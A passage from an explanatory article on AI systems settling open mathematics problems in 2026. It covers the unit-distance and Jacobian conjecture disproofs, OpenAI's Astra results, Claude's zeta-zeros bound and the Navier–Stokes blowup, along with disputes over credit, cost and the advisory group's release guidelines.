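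OpenAI had also believed its proof for question 2 was correct, until the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis convinced it otherwise. The company had mathematicians on staff, only a handful of proofs to check, and good reason to check them carefully. Research-level proofs written in prose can evidently look right to capable readers and still be wrong.

The model had human help in reaching five out of ten. OpenAI staff sometimes suggested that it retry a strategy that had looked promising, and they asked it to expand some proofs after experts had commented. For some questions, they picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI disclosed all this and acknowledged that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation. It also published all ten attempts, including those it didn't believe were correct, which is more than most announcements offer.

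The organizers tightened the rules for the next round by running and grading the systems themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), published in June, describes this formal benchmark, in which they tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic systems built on public models, one from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, one from UCLA, and one from Princeton.

### Successes make news and failures don't

Tao warned in January that people rarely publish negative results, while positive ones spread widely. With hundreds of open problems, several strong models and many enthusiasts, even a 1% success rate produces a steady stream of announcements. Readers who see only those will think the models are far more reliable than they are.

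*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) restates the claim that AI can do research mathematics as a template with blanks: some tools, at some expense, with some human supervision, can do some tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. Many announcements specify only the tool and the task.

One remedy is to fix the list of problems before anyone tries them. *About FrontierMath* describes a benchmark that Epoch AI built entirely from unsolved problems whose solutions a computer can check, so nobody has to read failed proofs. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead samples conjectures at random from mathematicians' papers. Epoch AI's benchmark is easier to grade, but it leaves out most conjectures that need a proof in prose.

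Unchecked proofs also create work for other people. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people without the background to judge AI output were posting papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human had read or was going to read. Anyone who does check these papers has to spend time on many wrong proofs to find the few that are right.

Still, hidden failures matter much less for judging the best a model can do than for estimating how reliable or expensive it is. By spring 2026 the best results were getting better. Price gave ChatGPT problem 1196, a 60-year-old question about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, and it returned a proof he couldn't check himself. Barreto helped him find experts who could. Tao said in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* that everyone who had worked on the problem had started with the same standard moves, while the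 model had taken an entirely different route. Daniel Litt, who had been relatively unimpressed by AI's earlier Erdős solutions, told Nature that this one was "reasonably interesting". In May, OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture won much stronger praise.

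## Long-standing conjectures settled, May to August 2026

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved the unit-distance conjecture, a claim about points in the plane that goes back to a 1946 paper by Erdős. By mid-August, AI had also refuted the Jacobian conjecture, produced ten more results for OpenAI and made a large advance on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Some people had worked for years on these problems, which were much better known than most of the Erdős problems that AI had solved over the winter. Few specialists had spent much time on those.

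### The unit-distance conjecture

The problem is to place *n* points in the plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly 1 apart. Nine points in a row, spaced 1 apart, give 8 such pairs. A 3 by 3 grid with the same spacing gives 12, six horizontal and six vertical, and a large square grid gives about 2*n*.

Erdős found that rescaling a grid can give more pairs of points at distance 1. In a 5 by 5 grid, 40 pairs of points are 1 apart, but 48 pairs are a chess knight's move apart, which is a distance of √5. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √5 puts those 48 pairs at distance 1. In a large grid, some distances are even more common. For example, √65 is the length of a step of 8 across and 1 up, and also of 7 across and 4 up, so most points have 16 others at that distance. By choosing the best distance for each *n*, Erdős got about *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs, where *C* is a constant.

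As *n* grows, log log *n* slowly grows too, so the exponent falls towards 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better, meaning that for any fixed *ε* above 0, the number of unit distances would stay below *n*^(1+*ε*) once *n* was large enough. He eventually offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is far higher, at about *n*^(4/3).

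OpenAI's model proved that for some fixed *δ* above 0, there are infinitely many *n* for which some arrangement of *n* points has at least *n*^(1+*δ*) unit distances, but it didn't give a value for *δ*. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, worked one out in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) gives the resulting exponent as 1.014114. The gain is small. Ignoring constants, *n*^0.014 doesn't reach 10 until *n* is about 10^71. But the conjecture ruled out every fixed gain, so any positive *δ* refutes it.

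### How the construction works

If we write the point (*a*, *b*) as the complex number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1, the grid becomes a number system called the Gaussian integers. Two points are 1 apart when their difference has length 1, so a good arrangement needs many numbers of length 1. We can find them by factoring primes in the Gaussian integers. For example, 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), and both factors have length √5, so dividing the first by the second gives (3 + 4*i*)/5, which has length 1. The prime 13 factors in the same way and gives (5 + 12*i*)/13, and multiplying such numbers together gives more of them. Each new prime also makes the denominators larger, so the grid becomes finer and has more points.

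Erdős in effect stayed with the Gaussian integers and used more primes as *n* grew. The model instead kept the same primes and used larger and larger number systems, in which those primes split into more and more factors.

Each of these systems has a size, *f*, and its numbers form a lattice in a space with *f* complex coordinates. The proof takes the lattice points in a bounded region and keeps one coordinate of each, which gives a set of points in the plane. The useful differences have length 1 in every coordinate, so the pairs they connect are still 1 apart in the plane.

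The number of points and the number of unit distances both grow exponentially with *f*. Suppose, for illustration, that there are at most 100^*f* points and at least 110^*f* unit distances. Since 110 is about 100^1.02, the number of unit distances is at least the number of points to the power 1.02, whatever *f* is. The gain therefore doesn't fade as it does in Erdős's grid.

This works only if the lattices don't become too sparse as *f* grows. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich published results in 1964 that guarantee an infinite sequence of suitable number systems. Number theorists knew these results well but didn't expect them to have consequences for points in the plane.

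In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by nine mathematicians, Sawin explained why people had missed the construction. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to choose one larger number system and take more and more of its points. Every such system gives the same bound as Erdős's, so nothing suggests that a sequence of systems would help. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample using systems of limited size. Tsimerman had also thought of letting the size grow, but that seemed "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

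### What the companion paper's authors thought of it

Timothy Gowers misheard the news at first and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether it would soon be "all over for mathematicians", and was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had disproved it. He thought a proof would probably have needed a major new idea, but he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

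Gowers suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. For this proof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, generalize the grid, and try number systems of increasing size. He guessed that the full list would be fairly short, and shorter than the one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated proof about a related question, how few different distances *n* points can have. Even so, he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation". He wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard.

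Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI had asked to check the proof, called it the first autonomous AI result "that I find exciting in itself" and not just as a sign of what was coming. He thought well-known problems with short, clever solutions had been rare, but suspected that many more would soon turn up. Specialists may believe the wrong answer, as they did here, or may not know the field needed for the solution. Tsimerman would have accepted the paper for any journal. He thought AI might have an advantage because it could "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" without getting overwhelmed.

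Melanie Matchett Wood was more guarded. She believed the experts who wrote the companion paper could have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent on the model's proof. But she added that without that proof, nobody would have had a reason to bring them together. That makes the result less a feat of insight but hardly less useful. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

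The model was general-purpose, and OpenAI was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. It generated the mathematics in one go, and people then improved the presentation with Codex, the company's coding tool. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Lijie Chen ran the model and that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof. Outside mathematicians also checked it and shortened the argument to a few pages in a companion paper. A formal version soon followed. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes its 14,831 lines of Lean, which assume two older theorems whose statements were checked manually against their sources.

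### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller put in its current form in 1939, is about when a polynomial map can be reversed. Such a map takes a list of numbers and returns another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, (*x*, *y*) → (*x* + *y*², *y*) is easy to reverse, because the second output is *y*, and subtracting its square from the first gives *x*.

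The Jacobian determinant, calculated from the map's derivatives, measures how much the map stretches space near each point. Where it isn't 0, the map sends nearby points to different places. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map sends all points to different places, however far apart they are, and another polynomial map reverses it. This isn't obvious, because points can be separate from their neighbours and still overlap with points further away, as the steps of a spiral staircase do after one full turn when seen from above.

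On July 20, Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had found during the football World Cup final. The post opened with "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false", as Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* recounts. The map takes (*x*, *y*, *z*) to these three numbers:

```
(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
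2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). The first of these is easy to check, because almost every term is 0. For the second, *xy* = −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* are both −1/2. The three outputs are then

−13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

−3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Checking the determinant by hand takes longer but is routine. You differentiate each formula with respect to *x*, *y* and *z* and combine the nine results by the standard rule, and everything cancels except −2. Computer algebra software does this almost instantly, and the check doesn't depend on how the model found the map. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the counterexample the same day in Isabelle, a proof checker independent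 of Lean. Kevin Buzzard said in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) that a Lean check was done before he woke up in London.

A blind search would be very unlikely to find a map like this one. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on Terence Tao's blog *What's new*, points out that the determinant could have had 1,299 non-constant terms, all of which have to vanish. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

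Akhil Mathew, the University of Chicago mathematician who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that one could check the answer, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". By the next day, Tao had worked out most of an explanation. A cubic polynomial such as (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3) can be written as a linear factor times a quadratic in three ways, because any of its three roots can belong to the linear factor. The cubic alone doesn't show which root was chosen, but after a small change to a known factorization one can still tell, because the roots move only a little. Multiplication therefore sends nearby pairs of linear and quadratic polynomials to different cubics, provided the two polynomials in a pair share no root, while sending three distant pairs to the same cubic.

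This multiplication involves too many variables to be a counterexample by itself, so Tao had to reduce it to three dimensions. The remaining inputs form a set that looks curved but is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao could verify this, but he had no fully satisfying geometric explanation for it.

The counterexample also disproves the conjecture in every higher dimension. The two-dimensional case was still open when Tao wrote. Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia University, told Mashable that the result mostly shows that there are "a lot of polynomials", and that a proof of the conjecture would have been a much bigger achievement. Gowers had reacted similarly in May. Both results were constructions, so neither showed that a model could write a deep proof covering every case.

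### Ten results on August 1

OpenAI's next announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, included several proofs of that kind. They came from an internal version of Astra, the company's next major model. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), OpenAI published 249 pages of manuscripts along with Lean proofs of all ten results. Thomas Bloom rated the new results above the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, which he had listed among his top ten Erdős problems a month before it was disproved.

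Astra produced the first known example of a group that isn't sofic. A group is, roughly, a collection of moves that can be combined and undone, such as the ways of shuffling a deck of cards. The whole numbers under addition are an infinite group, but a finite deck can imitate them. In a deck of a thousand cards, moving the bottom card to the top can represent adding 1, and doing this twice can represent adding 2. Moving three cards and then four gives the same result as moving seven, just as adding 3 and then 4 is the same as adding 7. A group is sofic if shuffles of some finite deck can imitate any finite part of it as accurately as we like. After Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, every group anyone examined turned out to be sofic, but nobody could prove that all groups are. According to MathWorld, Astra's example comes from the binary Leavitt algebra, a structure algebraists already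 knew, and mathematicians have since constructed further examples.

Another result concerns Ramsey numbers. Any group of six people includes three who all know each other or three who are all strangers, but a group of five may not. In the general version, we link every two points and give each link one of *k* colours. The Ramsey number is the smallest number of points that guarantees a triangle of a single colour, so for two colours it is 6.

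This number grows at least as fast as 2^*k*. Two copies of a colouring that has no single-colour triangle can be joined by using a new colour for every link between them. The new colour can't form a triangle, because at least two of any three points are in the same copy. One extra colour therefore allows twice as many points. The open question was whether the growth stays below *c*^*k* for some larger fixed number *c*. Astra proved that no such *c* exists.

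A third result is about two players who each answer a question from a referee and can't communicate. If their best strategy wins 90% of the time, their chance of winning 100 separate rounds is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. But if the referee asks all 100 pairs of questions at once, each player can consider every question before answering any, and the chance might not fall as fast. Astra proved that it still falls exponentially when the players share quantum entanglement. The computer scientist Henry Yuen had proved a weaker, polynomial rate in 2016. According to thezvi's newsletter *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Yuen was in awe of the result, which started where his 2016 paper had left off, but disliked the write-up because it explained routine steps at length and then introduced the crucial one as if it were obvious.

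### What the $2,000 covers

OpenAI wrote that the tokens needed to find all the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total at the prices of its public model GPT-5.6 Sol. That is about $200 per result. Willison (2026) mistakenly took the $2,000 to be the cost of each problem.

The figure covers only the successful searches. Willison asked how much OpenAI had spent on problems the model didn't solve, and wanted to see the prompts. Noam Brown confirmed that the company had tried other major problems without success, but said it hadn't spent much on any of them. OpenAI didn't disclose how many problems it had failed to solve, so the cost per solution, including failed attempts, is unknown.

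It is also unclear how much of the success was due to Astra. Within a day, Alpöge had solved five of the ten problems with Fable, which was already on sale, using a generic prompt and no internet access. Gary Marcus mocked OpenAI for not having run such a comparison itself. The criticism is fair, but Alpöge already knew that an AI model could solve these problems, which OpenAI did not know when it started. Someone choosing from hundreds of open problems would pay for many failed attempts before finding five that a model could solve.

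### The dispute over uncredited ideas

OpenAI originally wrote that the ten problems "have seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Within days, specialists objected that two of the most exciting results relied on recent human work, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University objected to OpenAI's paper on sphere packing, which lowers the limit on how densely balls can fill a space with a very large number of dimensions. A standard method, due to Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies, proves such a limit by finding a function with special properties. OpenAI's paper applied a technique called the Mellin transform to these functions and presented this as its first innovation. In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*,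 Miller (2026) pointed out that the idea had already appeared prominently in a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator. OpenAI hadn't cited that paper, although it was the first result in an ordinary web search.

Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at the University of Cambridge, complained instead that the announcement of the non-sofic group proof made the field sound stuck, and he blamed "the big PR machine". The proof's key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, which he thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit in the manuscript. The Rényi Institute (2026) also stressed that the proof relies on two central results, one by its researcher Gábor Kun and one by Kun and Andreas Thom. Thom called the new argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

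OpenAI reworded its announcement. It told Scientific American that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results, was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians, and would make small updates to the paper that week. Miller had not received a reply by August 16.

Miller's specific complaint is strong because the earlier paper was easy to find. His broader charge, that the practice is systematic and points to research misconduct, goes further than his evidence; he wrote that he had stopped looking after the second page. He was also "deeply impressed" by the sphere-packing result, so the argument was about credit, not whether the proof was right.

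OpenAI had faced this problem before. In the May companion paper, Wood noted that the model's unit-distance proof didn't properly reference closely related ideas in the literature. When a person leaves out such a reference, she wrote, colleagues assume the person didn't know the earlier work. They can't assume that about a model trained on most of the literature. But the model may not be able to identify which paper an idea came from, so a separate search for earlier work is more important.

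### The zeros of the zeta function

Anthropic took more care over credit on August 10, when it announced a result about the Riemann zeta function. For a number *s* greater than 1, the function is the infinite sum

*ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

When *s* = 2, this is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, or about 1.645. Multiplying together the factors 1/(1 − 1/*p*^*s*), one for each prime *p*, gives the same value. For *s* = 2, that product starts 4/3 × 9/8 × 25/24. Because the sum and the product are equal, the function holds information about the primes.

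Bernhard Riemann allowed *s* to be a complex number, with a real and an imaginary part, and extended the function to values where the sum does not converge. A zero is an input for which the function equals 0. Some zeros are easy to find, at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The others all have a real part between 0 and 1, and each adds a correction to an estimate of the number of primes up to a given size. The critical line consists of the inputs whose real part is 1/2. The first zero on it is at about 1/2 + 14.13*i*. The Riemann hypothesis is that all these other zeros are on the critical line, which would keep the corrections as small as possible.

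There are infinitely many zeros, so mathematicians calculate the share on the line up to a given height and study how it changes as the height increases. They had proved that this share is at least 41.6% in the limit. Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. The remaining 32.8% may also be on the line, and nobody has ever found a zero off it.

Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the line would not settle the hypothesis, as Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* explained. Zeros off the line could still exist but be as rare as square numbers. Only 0.1% of the numbers up to a million are squares, and the share falls towards 0% as we count further, but there are infinitely many of them.

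Claude's proof combines earlier work by several mathematicians, including a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. It uses a quadratic form, an algebraic object in which zeros on the line contribute positive directions and zeros off the line contribute negative ones. The proof calculates two overall quantities, similar to a sum and a sum of squares, and deduces how many directions there must be without locating the zeros one by one. In the simplest inequality of this kind, if some numbers add up to 10 and their squares add up to 20, at least 10²/20 = 5 of them are positive. Anthropic thought the decisive step was having "the courage to treat the entire space", positive and negative directions together.

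### Thirty-one million tokens and some encouragement

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. It tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, and Sumner told it to try again. Over the next day and a half, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands and thousands of numerical checks against known zeros. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens of output.

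According to a footnote by Anthropic, two of the 60 copies developed the key ideas, and 13 others contributed ideas to those two. Another 30 tried to find new ideas and failed, 13 more checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. Sumner's messages were mostly variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Anthropic thinks these helped Claude overcome its initial doubt that it could make progress, and Anthropic had used similar encouragement for the Jacobian conjecture. It didn't report a comparison run without the encouragement, so the messages may have mattered only because they kept the model working.

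Claude had other copies of itself look for counterexamples, prove the result again from scratch, and download 54 papers to check that nobody had already found it. Alpöge and Ralph Furman, another Anthropic mathematician, then studied the proof and wrote a shorter version for experts. Two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper at short notice. Claude also worked with a member of staff on a Lean version, which passed a check by a standard tool that compares a proof with the intended statement.

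James Maynard, a mathematician at the University of Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". He also praised Anthropic for properly crediting earlier work. But he saw no way for this kind of approach to reach the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic didn't expect its techniques to either.

### How much people contributed

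None of the four announcements describes a person supplying a key mathematical idea while the model worked. People contributed mostly before the model started and after it finished.

| Result | Who chose the problem | Human input during the search | Human work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | OpenAI staff, from a collection of Erdős problems | None, according to Gowers | Checking, better presentation, a shorter proof and an explicit exponent |
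| Jacobian conjecture | Mathew suggested it to Alpöge | An encouraging prompt; little else is public | Independent checks and a geometric explanation |
| OpenAI's ten results | OpenAI staff | Prompts not published | Manuscripts, which staff prepared with the model |
| Zeros of the zeta function | Sumner set the Riemann hypothesis; Claude turned to a related question | A request to try again, and encouragement | Expert review, a shorter proof and help with the Lean version |

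"No human input" describes only the search. The models had learned from a large mathematical literature, and at least three of these announcements include proofs that depend on fairly recent papers. People also had to recognize which problems were worth trying. That mattered less than usual in the unit-distance case, because the model was working through a list and spent most of its reasoning trying to refute a conjecture that nearly all the experts believed.

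The zeta result differs from the others because Claude made progress on a question Sumner hadn't set, when he had asked for a different theorem. Claude then recommended that a human number theorist check its work. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, saw the result as further evidence that AI can do interesting research "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it".

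## Navier–Stokes and the release of 372 results, September and October 2026

On August 28, 2026, OpenAI began training an internal model that it described as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Eight days into training, thousands of copies of the model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In October, OpenAI released 372 results from the same model. For most of them, a single copy worked from a single prompt.

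### Can the speed of a fluid become infinite?

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. For a fluid of constant density, the main equation is

```
∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f
```

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each place and time, and the left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right side adds up the forces on the parcel: differences in the pressure *p*, friction with the neighbouring fluid (the viscosity *ν* sets its strength), and any external force *f*, such as gravity or the push of a propeller.

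The difficulty comes from the term (*u*·∇)*u*, in which the velocity multiplies its own rate of change, so fast motion can make itself faster. A much simpler equation shows the danger. If a speed *y* grows at the rate *y*² and starts at 1, then *y* = 1/(1 − *t*). It reaches 10 at *t* = 0.9 and 100 at *t* = 0.99, and becomes infinite at *t* = 1. Mathematicians call this a blowup or a singularity. Friction may or may not prevent it. If friction changes the growth rate to *y*² − *y*, a speed that starts at 1/2 dies away, but one that starts at 2 still becomes infinite, at about *t* = 0.69.

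In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the Navier–Stokes equations have solutions in a generalized sense, but nobody could show whether smooth motion in three dimensions always stays smooth. A blowup wouldn't mean real water can move infinitely fast, because water is made of molecules, while the equations treat it as continuous at every scale. In *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Quanta Magazine therefore expects no immediate practical consequences from the answer.

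### The version the model settled

The Clay Mathematics Institute's official statement of the problem has four versions, and a proof of any one counts as a solution. A proof of version A or B must show that without an external force, smooth motion stays smooth forever. Version A is set in unlimited space, and version B in a space that repeats at regular intervals. A proof of version C or D must show that for some smooth starting motion and some smooth external force, the motion does not stay smooth.

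The model proved C and D. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid at rest until a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex forms and spirals inward, getting longer and thinner. The central region shrinks and speeds up without limit, but the fluid's energy stays finite.

Statements A and C could both be true, because A assumes no external force and C allows one. The proof therefore leaves open whether a fluid with no external force acting on it can blow up.

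Allowing a force does not make the problem trivial, because a force chosen to produce a given blowup usually becomes infinite too. One finds that force by putting the motion into the equation and taking whatever is left over. In the simple equation, suppose *y* grows at the rate *y*² + *f*, and we want *y* = 2/(1 − *t*). Its growth rate is 2/(1 − *t*)², while *y*² is 4/(1 − *t*)², so the force has to be −2/(1 − *t*)², which also becomes infinite. For *y* = 1/(1 − *t*), the growth rate equals *y*², so no force is needed.

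The official problem requires a force that is smooth everywhere, including at the moment of the blowup. The terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity must therefore all become enormous but cancel almost perfectly, so that the remainder, which equals the force, stays smooth.

### Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's layers

Most of the strategy came from Diego Córdoba of Madrid's Institute for Mathematical Sciences and Luis Martínez-Zoroa of CUNEF University. They had worked outside the mainstream approach, which was to look for a singularity on a computer and then prove that numerical errors couldn't have created it. Most people in the field took that approach after 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a frictionless fluid in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions, and found a likely blowup. The cylinder has a wall, which may cause the blowup, and the Millennium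 problem allows no walls.

In his 2021 doctoral dissertation, which Córdoba supervised, Martínez-Zoroa introduced methods that needed no computer. As Quanta Magazine explains, the two build an infinite sequence of "layers". Each layer is a well-behaved solution with a smooth force, but all the layers combined contain a singularity.

Adding two solutions of the equations doesn't generally give another solution, because the equations multiply the velocity by itself. Just as (*a* + *b*)² contains an extra 2*ab*, combining two layers produces terms that neither had alone. In a construction like this, the force has to balance the terms that don't cancel. With infinitely many layers, these terms can add up to a rough force even when each one is smooth.

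Ripples on a line show how. Suppose the ripples from each layer are half as high as those from the last, but four times as closely spaced. The heights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1. But each set of ripples is twice as steep as the one before, so the slopes grow without limit and the total is a jagged curve. If the heights were 1/2, 1/16, 1/512 and so on, falling ever faster, the slopes would shrink as well, and the total would be smooth. (The real construction is far more complicated, but the competition between size and spacing is similar.)

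By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had constructed a blowup for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, but the force they used was still rough. The missing step was to make the force smooth without losing the blowup.

### 10,000 agents and 88 hours

On Tuesday, September 1, people at OpenAI heard a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. The company had a new model that was doing unusually well on its benchmarks, so it tried the model on all the Millennium problems still open and a few other important problems. The model's agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups and could exchange messages within their own group.

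OpenAI gave separate groups different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups received A and B and tried to show that the motion stays smooth, while others received C and D and looked for a blowup. OpenAI therefore did not have to guess the answer in advance. The guess had mattered in May, when the unit-distance conjecture turned out to be false although most experts had believed it.

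The agents also worked on problems that OpenAI considered easier, including whether the Euler equations can blow up with no external force. Nearly 100 agents found a blowup after about 50 hours, which surprised the company. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also switched them to a further-trained version of the model when one became available.

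The groups tried various approaches. Staff later used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts for the others. The group that solved the problem had received one of these prompts. It ran about 10,000 agents at once and finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to produce and check a formal proof in Lean.

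Work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages, out of 300 billion tokens and 4.9 million messages for all the problems. Averaged over 10,000 agents, the Navier–Stokes work comes to about 13 million tokens and 270 messages each.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars. That fits Willison's calculation that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, including $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes. Nobody outside the company knows what the internal model costs to run, however. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the $1 million prize.

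People were more involved in this search than in any of the summer's results. They decided which problem looked most promising, moved agents to it, supplied the Euler solution and passed ideas between groups. OpenAI says the ideas came from the agents, so the people's role was closer to managing a research institute than to doing the mathematics.

### The dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge

Just before midnight on September 7, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released results he had obtained with Levent Alpöge, who worked at Anthropic. With help from several companies' models, they had completed Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's program for the three-dimensional Euler equations, producing a blowup with a smooth force. They had checked the proof in Lean by August 22 and had planned to spend longer making it readable. They also believed they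 had a blowup for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes, but hadn't finished verifying it.

The rumor that prompted OpenAI to start work was a distorted account of Buckmaster and Alpöge's progress. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and then adopted their method. He was especially suspicious of OpenAI's use of an external force because he knew of almost nobody else taking that approach. He and Alpöge had also used OpenAI's tools throughout the project. Buckmaster said he didn't know whether OpenAI had used their data, and that he wasn't accusing anyone.

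OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it was public, and that nobody had accessed user data to solve the problem. After finishing its own proof, it had contacted the pair because it believed they had solved Navier–Stokes too, and had offered to release the results together and recognize their priority. OpenAI recognizes that the pair were first to the forced Euler result. Bubeck said the model had solved its own Euler problem by totally different means, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, according to Scientific American.

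The similar method is weak evidence of copying. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published the approach, and the agents could search the literature. Versions C and D also allow an external force, so a group that received version C didn't need inside information to think of using one. OpenAI's unforced Euler result also points to independent work, because a blowup is harder to produce without an external force than with one.

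OpenAI wrote that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it couldn't rule it out. The dates allow for this, since the pair had verified their Euler proof six days before training of the new model began. Nobody has shown that it happened, but outsiders can't check. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) described the wider issue as whether scientists can safely use an AI company's tools on unpublished discoveries. OpenAI's own statement gives mathematicians some reason to hesitate before doing so.

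The rumor clearly influenced the outcome. OpenAI says it inspired the whole effort, and knowing that a famous problem may have been solved helps in deciding where to spend several million dollars.

Both sides owed much to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story. Buckmaster thought Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. Martínez-Zoroa said it would have been nice to do it themselves, but was happy for Buckmaster.

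### The Advisory Group on Mathematics and AI

On September 21, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The company had not published the proofs and wanted advice on how to release them.

OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They preferred an independent group, so with OpenAI's agreement they formed the AGMAI and invited others to join. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers and Melanie Matchett Wood, who had both commented on the unit-distance proof in May, and the physicist Edward Witten.

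Many mathematicians suspected that AGMAI was a front for OpenAI. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) wrote that the members were unpaid and had accepted no limits on their public statements beyond the obvious confidentiality requirements. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provided their technical support. Hairer acknowledged that the initial push had come from OpenAI, in response to a critical public statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

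AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens with a request that AI companies stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers can't use, which OpenAI was unlikely to grant. The rest of the document is advice for companies that continue such testing.

If a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated proof, that person should publish it in the usual way, submit it to a journal and give talks. If nobody understands it yet, the company should search the literature for related ideas, cite them, and have a model rewrite the proof in the style of a normal paper. The company should also formalize the proof where possible, deposit it in a repository that no AI company controls, and disclose the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and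 the estimated cost. The group wanted companies to pay for the work of understanding the proofs, but not to direct it.

The most valuable recommendation for measuring AI progress was that a company releasing many results at once should explain how it chose the problems and report how many others of comparable difficulty its models had failed to solve. OpenAI hadn't done this for its ten results in August.

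### One agent, one prompt

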